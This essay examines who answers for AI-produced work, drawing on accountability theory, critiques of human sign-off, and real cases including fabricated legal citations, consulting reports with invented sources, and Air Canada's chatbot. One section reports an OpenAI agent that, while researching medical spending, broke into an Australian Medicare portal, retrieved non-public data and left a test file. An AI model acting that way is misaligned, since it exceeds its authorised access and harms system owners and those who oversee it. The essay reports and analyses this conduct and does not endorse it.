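# Accountability for AI-produced work and human oversight in organizations

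## What is the difference between governing machine work and handing over judgment?

Accountability for work produced by artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who must explain and justify the work, and who bears the consequences if it is wrong. AI systems now draft reports, write code, prepare decisions and take actions in business software, but the people and organizations that use them still answer to clients, courts and regulators for the results. Writers on management, law, psychology and computer science disagree about how much human checks on AI work contribute to this accountability.

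Suppose a consulting firm has a language model draft a report for a food wholesaler choosing a site for a new warehouse. An employee reads the draft, changes some wording and approves it. The wholesaler then signs a lease based on the report's demand forecast. If the forecast turns out to rest on a figure the model made up, the wholesaler will want to know how that happened, and someone at the firm will have to explain it.

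Many people who work on AI governance hold that a firm needs two things to answer for machine work. It needs staff who can govern the work, meaning that they understand it well enough to reject it and have the standing to do so. It also needs checkpoints, points where work cannot proceed until someone has examined and accepted it. The sign-off is the recorded act by which a named person accepts the work as fit for use. Promise Akwaowo, who works on AI governance at Royal Mail Group, makes this case in an article for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. In Akwaowo's experience, things go wrong when staff treat an AI output as a decision rather than an input to one. A claims system may take in information, assess eligibility and reply within seconds, and without a checkpoint it will approve or reject claims that nobody has validated.

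Small firms do much the same thing without using these terms. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes the "release work" people do before an AI draft leaves the firm. They go back to a search engine, check primary sources and in some firms divide the review among colleagues. A legal partner in the study would not rely on AI for current law without some way to verify that it was up to date. These accounts describe what people do and recommend, but they don't show how many errors such checks catch, which is what most of the dispute is about.

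### Accountability, responsibility and liability

The standard definition of accountability comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) describes a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but his definition fits the warehouse case well enough. The consulting firm is the actor and the wholesaler is a forum. If the wholesaler sues, the court is another forum. Inside the firm, the partner in charge of the account is a forum for the employee.

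Outsiders often cannot tell who contributed what to an organization's conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding accountable the organization as a whole, whoever is at the top, every member, or each person for their own part. The wholesaler will probably hold the whole firm accountable, but if the firm wants to avoid a repeat, it has to find out what each person did, which is slower.

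Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition because they separate being held to account from merely volunteering information. These consequences can be informal, such as damage to a reputation. Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability. The firm could disclose that it used AI and log every prompt, and still nobody might be entitled to question it about either. Control is broader than accountability, since a manager can direct conduct by giving orders that nobody ever has to justify. Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, but people who expect questions tend to adjust what they do beforehand, and much of the practical case for checkpoints depends on this.

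*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same scheme with AI as the actor and concludes that there is no accountability without sanction. Kun proposes that the forum question a responsible party, such as the developer or operator, and that its judgments lead to changes in the system. Changing a model may well improve its later reports, but it gives the wholesaler nobody to question about this one.

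*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats responsibility and liability as parts of accountability. It describes responsibility as obligations defined in advance, and liability as legal responsibility with sanctions. For an organization, it is more useful to keep the three separate. The employee's responsibility was to check the forecast, a duty set before the draft arrived. Accountability means having to explain afterwards why the check missed the invented figure, with consequences that depend on the explanation. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, and it can exist without personal fault. An insurer might settle the wholesaler's claim in full without anyone explaining the figure.

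When a firm hands work to a machine or a vendor, accountability doesn't automatically move with it either. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) separates the place where a task gets done from the place where evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility sit. Cheap AI tools can let a firm move the task without moving the rest. In the paper's theory, whether accountability can move too depends on how much it costs to establish that an output is correct and defensible, and on whether responsibility for it can pass to another party by contract or professional rule. The consulting firm can buy its drafting from an AI company for very little, but the wholesaler's contract is still with the consulting firm.

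### What counts as human oversight

Human oversight happens while an AI system is in use, before anyone has to give an account. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a working definition from a 2025 seminar of researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it.

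Oversight is deliberate only if someone assigns the job and trains the person who does it. This excludes much of what firms might like to count, such as an employee happening to spot an odd number while fixing the page layout, even though the catch helps the client. The work is often divided, with one person reading individual outputs and another watching for trends, and how to arrange those layers is a separate design question. To intervene, a person must recognize that something is wrong and be able to change the outcome.

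Gaube and colleagues judge how effective oversight is by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a count of completed approvals does not measure. They distinguish three levels of ambition. At one level, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At another, the person detects and corrects its errors. At the most demanding level, the person relies on the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, so that the two together do better than either would alone. Gaube and colleagues also warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

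Oversight and accountability can exist separately. A night-shift operator may watch a system closely and stop it when necessary, though no one ever asks for an explanation, while a director may answer to shareholders for a system that nobody watches. The claim under study is that organizations need to combine both at the checkpoint.

AI agents make monitoring harder. A chatbot returns one output per request, while an agent plans and takes actions with tools. In the warehouse case, it might query the sales database, run the forecast, write the report and email it to the client. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that checking the finished output will not reliably reveal errors made along the way, and that the intermediate steps accumulate faster than a person can read them. Agents that keep stopping to ask permission cause "approval fatigue", in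 which users no longer pay close attention to what they approve.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and overlook evidence against it. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), a commentary by the social scientist Nelson Lim, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system missed something. An employee who passes on the invented figure makes an error of commission. An employee who overlooks a rival's depot next door because the model's output didn't mention it makes an error of omission. Lim also reports that experimenters reduced automation bias by making participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. If the same is true in offices, accountability improves the review itself, as well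 as establishing who answers for a failed one.

### A reviewer with no preparer to question

Long before AI, professional firms had one person prepare work and another review it, with each accountable for a part. Frank Ng, a retired chief executive, argued in a 2026 column for the Hong Kong newspaper *The Standard* that having AI prepare the work breaks this arrangement, even though the workflow diagram barely changes. A reviewer could ask a human preparer where a number came from and why they chose one source over another. A model can also generate an explanation, but it may not describe how the model reached the result, and the model faces no consequences if the answer is wrong. Ng compares the reviewer to a chef who must certify everything that happened in a kitchen by tasting the finished plate, and concludes that the reviewer is now the only one in the process who is accountable.

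Relying on human preparers was never entirely safe, because they also misremember and cover things up. But a junior analyst had something to lose, and so had a reason to mention before the meeting that the growth figure looked shaky. The reviewer of an AI draft cannot count on such a warning. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, also points out that AI output tends to get less scrutiny than it needs because it looks polished. Checking it properly takes time from the same skilled people whose workload the organization hoped to cut.

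Workers seem to share Ng's view of where accountability belongs. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees about the qualities they wanted in human and AI co-workers. In 59% of the explanations they gave for their ratings of an AI co-worker on qualities such as owning the outcome, employees said that accountability had to remain human.

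### The same report, approved in two ways

Suppose an analyst and an account manager at the consulting firm each approve the same draft unchanged. The analyst traced the forecast to the regional sales data, tried a less favorable growth rate and found that the recommended site still came out ahead. The account manager approved the draft because it read well. The client gets the same document either way, and the firm's system stores the same sign-off. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) makes a related point about hiring software: the record lists an approval as a human decision but does not show whether the person had any other practical option.

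The account manager outsourced judgment, meaning that they accepted a machine's conclusion without their own grounds for doing so. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) calls the result "unowned judgment" and illustrates it with academic peer review. A reviewer may let a model suggest a criticism of a paper, assess it independently, agree with it and be able to defend it. Another may submit the same criticism with no idea whether it is sound. A record of who typed what would not distinguish the two reviewers. In 2026, the organizers of the International Conference on Machine Learning used hidden prompts to detect reviewers who had broken a no-AI rule, and rejected hundreds of submissions over the apparent violations. Ye objects that this kind of detection identifies AI use but doesn't show whether the reviewer could have defended the review.

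Questioning would distinguish the analyst from the account manager. Ye proposes checkpoints for the judgments that matter most, where a person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to a challenge and take charge of any correction. The partner could ask both of them why the report prefers the northern site and what evidence would have changed the recommendation, and only the analyst could answer without going back to the model. Ye's position paper does not test whether such checkpoints work, but it does identify something a firm could look for.

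A person can have their own grounds for relying on a machine's work without redoing all of it. People don't usually recalculate a spreadsheet's sums by hand, because long experience has shown that spreadsheets add correctly. Someone who knows from measured results how often a model gets a certain kind of task right also has grounds for relying on it for that kind of task. A polished first page does not provide such grounds.

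Most workers ask for less than Ye does. In the survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, about 990 of the respondents described good and bad practice when a co-worker shares AI-supported work. Of their answers, 63.6% mentioned reading and verifying the work before sharing it, and 21.8% mentioned understanding it well enough to explain it and answer for it. The question was open-ended, so people who left out the second point might well agree with it if asked. Still, a sender can meet the more common standard by checking a list of facts without being able to defend the conclusion.

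### The case against human review

Critics reply that most review in practice resembles the account manager's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of every decision as the strongest but slowest form of human control, and adds that it degrades into rubber-stamping as volume grows. The delay then brings the firm little benefit, and the firm may even be worse off if the signature persuades everyone that the work has been properly checked. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns policymakers against confusing human presence with human judgment. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing because it implies a safety that the arrangement may not provide.

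A defender of checkpoints can accept all of this and argue that the remedy is better review. In *Who's in control of your business?*, Vincze (2026) wants firms to prove that someone owns each AI application and that people check its outputs, but also calls it "accountability theater" when a reviewer lacks the time, training or authority to challenge the machine.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that general-purpose AI models save organizations time and expertise only to the extent that people relax their oversight. With a narrow tool, a person only has to decide whether an output makes sense in a wider context. A general-purpose model automates the analysis itself, so checking it properly takes the time and expertise that the model was supposed to free up.

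That argument is strongest when checking an answer means working it out again, but often it doesn't. The analyst might trace the report's main figures to their sources in an hour, when writing the report would have taken a week. Finding what the report left out, however, requires someone who already knows the market. How much of the saving remains after checking therefore depends on the task, particularly on what Hydari and Muzaffar call verification cost.

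Some executives would rather have people set and manage the logic by which a system decides than verify its decisions one at a time. TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* reports that this approach was proposed at the MIT Sloan CIO Symposium in May 2026, where the investment executive Shadman Zafar called human-in-the-loop "the French fries of AI governance", a comfort food that spares firms the work of designing proper controls. Managing the logic can handle far more decisions than individual approval can. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that all review at the aggregate level reveals harm to individuals late, which in the wholesaler's case would be after the lease was signed.

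## Who has had to answer when AI-produced work went wrong?

The warehouse report is an invented example, but courts, governments and journalists have documented many real failures like it. Some accounts rest on court rulings or the parties' own letters. Others are allegations that no court has tested, so it isn't yet clear who was at fault.

### Invented citations in court filings

A lawyer who cites a past case to a judge vouches that the case exists and supports the argument. Language models sometimes make cases up. The first widely known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings, two lawyers used ChatGPT to answer an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned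 the cases, the two stood by them and handed in copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He faulted them for not checking the cases and for continuing to defend them after they were questioned.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database and teaches at the French business school HEC Paris, had found 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The quarterly number fell from 462 to 435 to 376 during the year, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't consider the total very large.

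The true number is certainly higher. Charlotin generally counts only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Many invented citations go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most state trial court rulings never appear where he could find them, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out. The recent fall could therefore be partly because the remaining errors are harder to spot.

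*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the known cases involve people representing themselves. These people have no law license to lose, and courts treat them unevenly. Among the Florida rulings listed in *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), one court only warned a self-represented litigant, while another imposed sanctions. Lawyers can expect less patience from courts. The same opinion quotes a federal appeals court's view that ignorance of the risks no longer excuses a lawyer who files an AI-generated brief without verifying it.

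In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a lawyer asked Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal to review a trial judge's order. By his own account he had a checking procedure, but his petition cited a case that did not exist and real cases that did not say what he claimed. Nobody appeared for the other side, and the judges identified many of the false citations themselves. They dismissed the petition on June 30, 2026, and ordered him to explain why they should not sanction him.

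The lawyer answered that he normally has AI software research and write a first draft, then verifies every citation and revises the text. He said he had done so here and had removed all the fake citations, but had made his final edits in the wrong version and filed the AI's original draft. He accepted responsibility and promised to check in future that he was filing the right document. The court did not decide whether this account was true, but held that filing the wrong draft did not excuse his failure to verify the citations in the document he filed. On August 12 it referred him to the Florida Bar, which can bring disciplinary proceedings.

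The judges also read the draft that he said he had meant to file. It left out every ruling that denies the court jurisdiction over such a petition, a point Florida courts had settled by 1979 at the latest. The judges treated this as a breach of the duty of competence, even if he was telling the truth. His check, if it happened, removed the false cases but did not reveal that the petition could not succeed. Checking each citation in a draft will not turn up cases the draft leaves out.

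An Omaha lawyer told Nebraska's Supreme Court in February 2026 that he had uploaded a working draft by mistake, from a computer that later malfunctioned, and denied using AI. The justices were not convinced and referred him for discipline, according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The court had received a different text from the one the clerk checked, which the Florida lawyer said had also happened in his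 case.

Penalties vary widely. In March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record, according to KIOS. Clients do not always suffer. The Louisiana judge still granted part of the motion, and Charlotin told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that some lawyers win despite the invented material because they were right on the merits. But opposing parties pay their own lawyers to look for cases that don't exist, and a $1,000 fine may be far less than the cost of that search.

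### Consulting firms that published invented sources

Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government is unusually well documented because two departments later released their correspondence with the firm. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered the 237-page final report in July 2025 for A$440,000.

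Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter that the Department of Finance released. The client had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analyzing computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte classed both tasks as publishing work. The team's training had stressed checking all outputs against the source material. The firm said staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

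Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in the published version. According to The Independent's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, he said he first noticed a book he had never heard of, attributed to a Sydney law professor but outside her field. He thought an invented quotation from a federal judge was more serious, because the report was in effect an audit of the department's compliance with the law. Rudge alerted the media, and a journalist's questions reached the department on August 22.

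Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had advised its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, of the nature and cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the client department, disputed this in a letter the department released. She wrote that Deloitte had apologized for poorly transcribed references but had never told the department that generative AI was the cause. She demanded the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back, citing the problems with the report and Deloitte's acknowledgement that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

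Deloitte repaid less than a quarter of its fee, and the Australian Greens complained about the size of the refund in *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The firm maintained that its findings and recommendations stood, and the department agreed that the report's substance had not changed.

In a second, much more serious round of checking, Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a comprehensive review, and the firm sent a corrected report in September 2025. In February 2026 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced that version with one containing further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

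Deloitte was soon in trouble again, this time in Western Australia, where the state government had paid it $166,000 to study a merger of three universities. The report contained invented references and serious arithmetic errors. In one scenario, it gave the total of $514 million and $145 million in costs as $399 million instead of $659 million, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*. Deloitte had disclosed that it used AI to gather research, summarize information and proofread. None of those uses obviously explains the arithmetic errors, so they may have been human mistakes that nobody caught.

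The WA government asked Deloitte for a refund in October 2026 over a flawed AI-aided report (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). It later suspended Deloitte from most state government work for three months, when the firm had still not repaid the money (HeadTopics, *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*). Deloitte called the errors minor. For a firm that sells to governments, a three-month suspension may well cost more than the refund.

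The other three Big Four accounting firms were similarly embarrassed in 2026, but by reports published under their own names. EY Canada withdrew a report on fraud in loyalty programs after GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, examined its 27 citations. More than 70% were invented or wrong, according to Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after GPTZero found that only five of its 45 citations correctly pointed to the source. Organizations including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service also said that KPMG's descriptions of how they used AI were untrue or misleading, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*.

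According to *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026), PwC's Middle East reports contained fake footnotes and a web address ending in "chatgpt.com". GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such problems, so its estimates of how much text a model wrote deserve some caution. It is much easier to establish whether a cited article exists, since anyone can look for it.

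No client had paid for the EY report, which the firm stressed was unconnected to client projects, according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*. Nobody therefore had a contract to enforce, and the visible consequence was bad publicity. KPMG responded that it expects its people to follow guidelines that include human oversight to validate content and verify sources. The firm therefore already had a rule requiring the check, but the report stayed online for months.

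### Air Canada's chatbot

Sometimes an AI-produced statement reaches a customer without anyone checking it. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, he could buy a ticket, travel, and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

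In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, after the airline's chatbot misstated a policy. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he rejected the idea. He held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers replied that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

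Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. He awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the case involved very little money, but it is an early and clear ruling that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. The company that supplied the software was not a party, and Moffatt did not have to work out who had built it.

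### The nH Predict lawsuit

The US insurer UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over an algorithm called nH Predict. Its subsidiary naviHealth used the algorithm to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center after leaving the hospital. The families of two patients who had died sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. The family of one patient, Gene Lokken, says it paid for about a year of his care.

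The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that more than 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 90% figure can't be read as the algorithm's error rate, though it is often repeated as one. If both figures are right, they suggest that the appeals process caught a very small share of any errors.

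People were supposed to check the algorithm's estimate before it affected a patient's care. In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that naviHealth gave its case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted, and that managers later narrowed the target to 1%. A case manager who often disagreed with the algorithm would then look like a poor performer, however good the reasons. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide for planning care.

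In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed. The contract claim rests on insurance documents in which UnitedHealth told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true, so the ruling lets them try to prove their case but is not a finding that an algorithm denied anyone care.

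### The agent that broke into a Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It retrieved public and non-public data and created a small test file on the server.

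OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past runs. The company notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, almost 12 weeks after the breach. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and agency staff first saw the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

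OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records and that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the company's delay but also wanted investigators to examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

OpenAI eventually chose to explain itself. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that such notification was at their discretion. No penalty followed, and OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for this breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had opened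 no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of a formal report doesn't by itself establish that no offense took place. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that Australia would prosecute humans who did such hacking, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The government has since accepted 18 recommendations from a review, including mandatory reporting and a possible criminal offense of failing to prevent such conduct.

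### Who paid, and what a better reviewer could have caught

| Case | Who noticed | Who bore the consequence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Opposing lawyers and the court | Two lawyers and their firm, $5,000 | Court ruling |
| *JMOR Properties* | The judges | The lawyer, referred to the Florida Bar | Court ruling; his account of the drafts is untested |
| Deloitte, federal report | An outside academic | The firm, A$97,587 | The parties' letters |
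| EY and KPMG reports | GPTZero | The firms, in bad publicity | Published analysis; both firms withdrew the reports |
| Air Canada | The passenger | The airline, about C$812 | Tribunal ruling |
| nH Predict | Patients' families and former employees | Undecided | Allegations and press reports |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, within about two months | Nobody so far | Official documents and OpenAI's statements |

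The person who signed the work was penalized mainly in the court cases, where a professional rule attaches duties to the signature. Clients and customers pursued the firm because they had dealt with it. No AI supplier was held accountable for a customer's careless use of its model. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so there was no customer to blame, and the law had no ready penalty for the company.

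Outsiders noticed most of these failures, and in the court and consulting cases they could easily prove that cited sources did not exist. If Deloitte's staff had instead accepted a model's weak argument with genuine footnotes, Rudge would have found it much harder to convince a journalist that anything was wrong. The documented cases therefore probably overrepresent invented sources compared with bad judgment. They also leave out every error that a reviewer caught before publication, so they cannot show how often review works.

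A better reviewer could have prevented most of the invented citations by looking up each source and reading the relevant passage, which is tedious but needs no special insight. The reviewer would have had to check the final text. In Louisiana the text changed after the clerk checked it, and the Florida lawyer blamed a mix-up between versions. Deloitte's errors entered during formatting, after the analysis was done, when people may have thought the risky part was over. Catching the jurisdiction problem in the Florida petition also required a reviewer who knew the law well enough to ask whether the petition should be filed at all.

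Air Canada could hardly have had an employee approve every chatbot reply before a customer saw it. But someone could have checked the chatbot's answers against the fare policy before launch, or limited the chatbot to quoting the policy page. The people who make these decisions about the system never see the conversation that goes wrong.

If the reporting about naviHealth's target is accurate, more skilled case managers would have made little difference. Even if they recognized that a patient needed another two weeks, the target would have given them a strong reason to follow the estimate. Blaming them for a wrongful denial would put them in what researchers call a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little power to control.

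Reviewing the finished work would have helped even less in the Medicare case. A person reading the agent's summary of medical spending might have found every figure correct without knowing how the agent got them. By then the break-in had already happened. Preventing it would have required limits on what the agent could access, or monitoring that could stop the agent partway through.

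## What must a person know and control to answer for work a machine did?

Nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break into the Medicare portal, and the company documented the break-in only weeks later. Most people think it is unfair to blame someone for something they did not know about and could not have prevented. If they are right, nobody is to blame for some harms involving AI. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

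### Matthias's argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument that gave the problem its name. He was writing about machines that keep learning while they operate. In outline:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among suitable alternatives.
2. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control, because the manual specifies what the machine will do. By running it as the manual directs, the operator accepts responsibility. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead.
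3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it runs and often stores what it has learned in a form that nobody can read. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. In one of his examples, an elevator learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the learning method works well on average, but Matthias thinks such statistics don't establish who is responsible for that particular failure.

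In a footnote he also rejects human sign-off as a solution. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if an expert were available, nobody would need the machine. This objection is weaker for the warehouse report, since the consulting firm has people who can check a forecast and uses the model only to save their time. It gets stronger as the model produces more work than the staff can check.

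A language model whose weights stay fixed between releases doesn't fit the third premise exactly, because it doesn't rewrite its rules while it drafts. But its developers still can't predict what it will generate for a given request, and the argument depends on little more than that.

### Answering for what one did not do

Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law has never required his first premise to hold. In most legal systems, an employer pays for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Employees also learn on the job, and employers cannot directly see what they know. Matthias himself remarks that people invented examinations and psychological tests because they cannot see what others know. The tribunal in the Air Canada case held the airline liable without asking whether anyone could have predicted the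 chatbot's answer.

This reply shows that somebody can be made to pay, but not that anybody deserves blame. Matthias may well be right that nobody does for some individual outputs, but he is too quick to extend that conclusion to the decisions people made around them. Someone chose the elevator, and someone decided how long it could leave a person waiting before an alarm went off. Matthias concedes part of this when he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without properly advertising their dangers.

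Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that when an AI agent deletes a company's live systems, one person had defined its permissions and another had authorized its deployment. Calling the agent "autonomous" draws attention away from those decisions. Medsker and Virmani also accept that no single person controls the whole chain from training to deletion. An apparent gap in accountability is therefore often Bovens's problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

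A person can also accept responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) propose "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of sufficiently high standing agrees to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if only the agreement connects them to its actions. A company could do the same by naming an executive who answers for an AI agent. The executive would have a strong reason to ask awkward questions before the launch.

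But promising to take the consequences doesn't make a person able to explain what happened. It also matters whether they could have declined. An executive who is well paid to accept a risk has made a bargain, while a trainee whose manager tells them to sign the release form has not.

### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask what control could mean when nobody directs each action. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep such control but disagreed about what it was. They give two conditions for it.

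Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Tracing requires that the outcome can be followed back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

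For the warehouse report, tracking means that the recommendation would have changed if the facts had been different. The forecast did not track demand, because its invented figure would have stayed the same even if the region's real demand had been half as large. The report should also have tracked the wholesaler's priorities, favoring a different site if the wholesaler cared more about fast deliveries than cheap rent. The analyst who tried a less favorable growth rate was, in effect, running a small tracking test.

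The account manager meets half of the tracing condition. They know that the client may complain to them, but they may not know that a model can make up a demand figure. Somebody else could meet the condition, such as the partner who chose the tool and had read about its failures. "In a position to understand" is a lenient standard, and a firm could stretch it to cover anyone it had sent a link to a training video.

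On this theory, a human signature is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Suppose a payment system blocks every transfer above a limit. It can track the company's reasons without anyone approving the transfers, and an investigator can trace it to the finance director who set the limit and knows what it does. The theory therefore partly supports the executives who would rather manage a system's logic than approve its decisions one by one. It doesn't specify how much tracking is enough, which is what a firm would most want to know when deciding whether to release a report.

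### Blame without power

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the wrong person can be held responsible when a highly automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light went out when the system sent a command to close a valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although they had acted on what the panel showed them.

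In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow calls a person who gets help from a machine a centaur, and a person who serves as the machine's assistant a reverse centaur. A hospital could buy AI to give its radiologists a second look at each scan, which would cost extra, or it could dismiss most of them and have the rest approve the machine's readings at high speed. Doctorow thinks the remaining radiologists' real job would be to take the blame when the machine misses a tumor.

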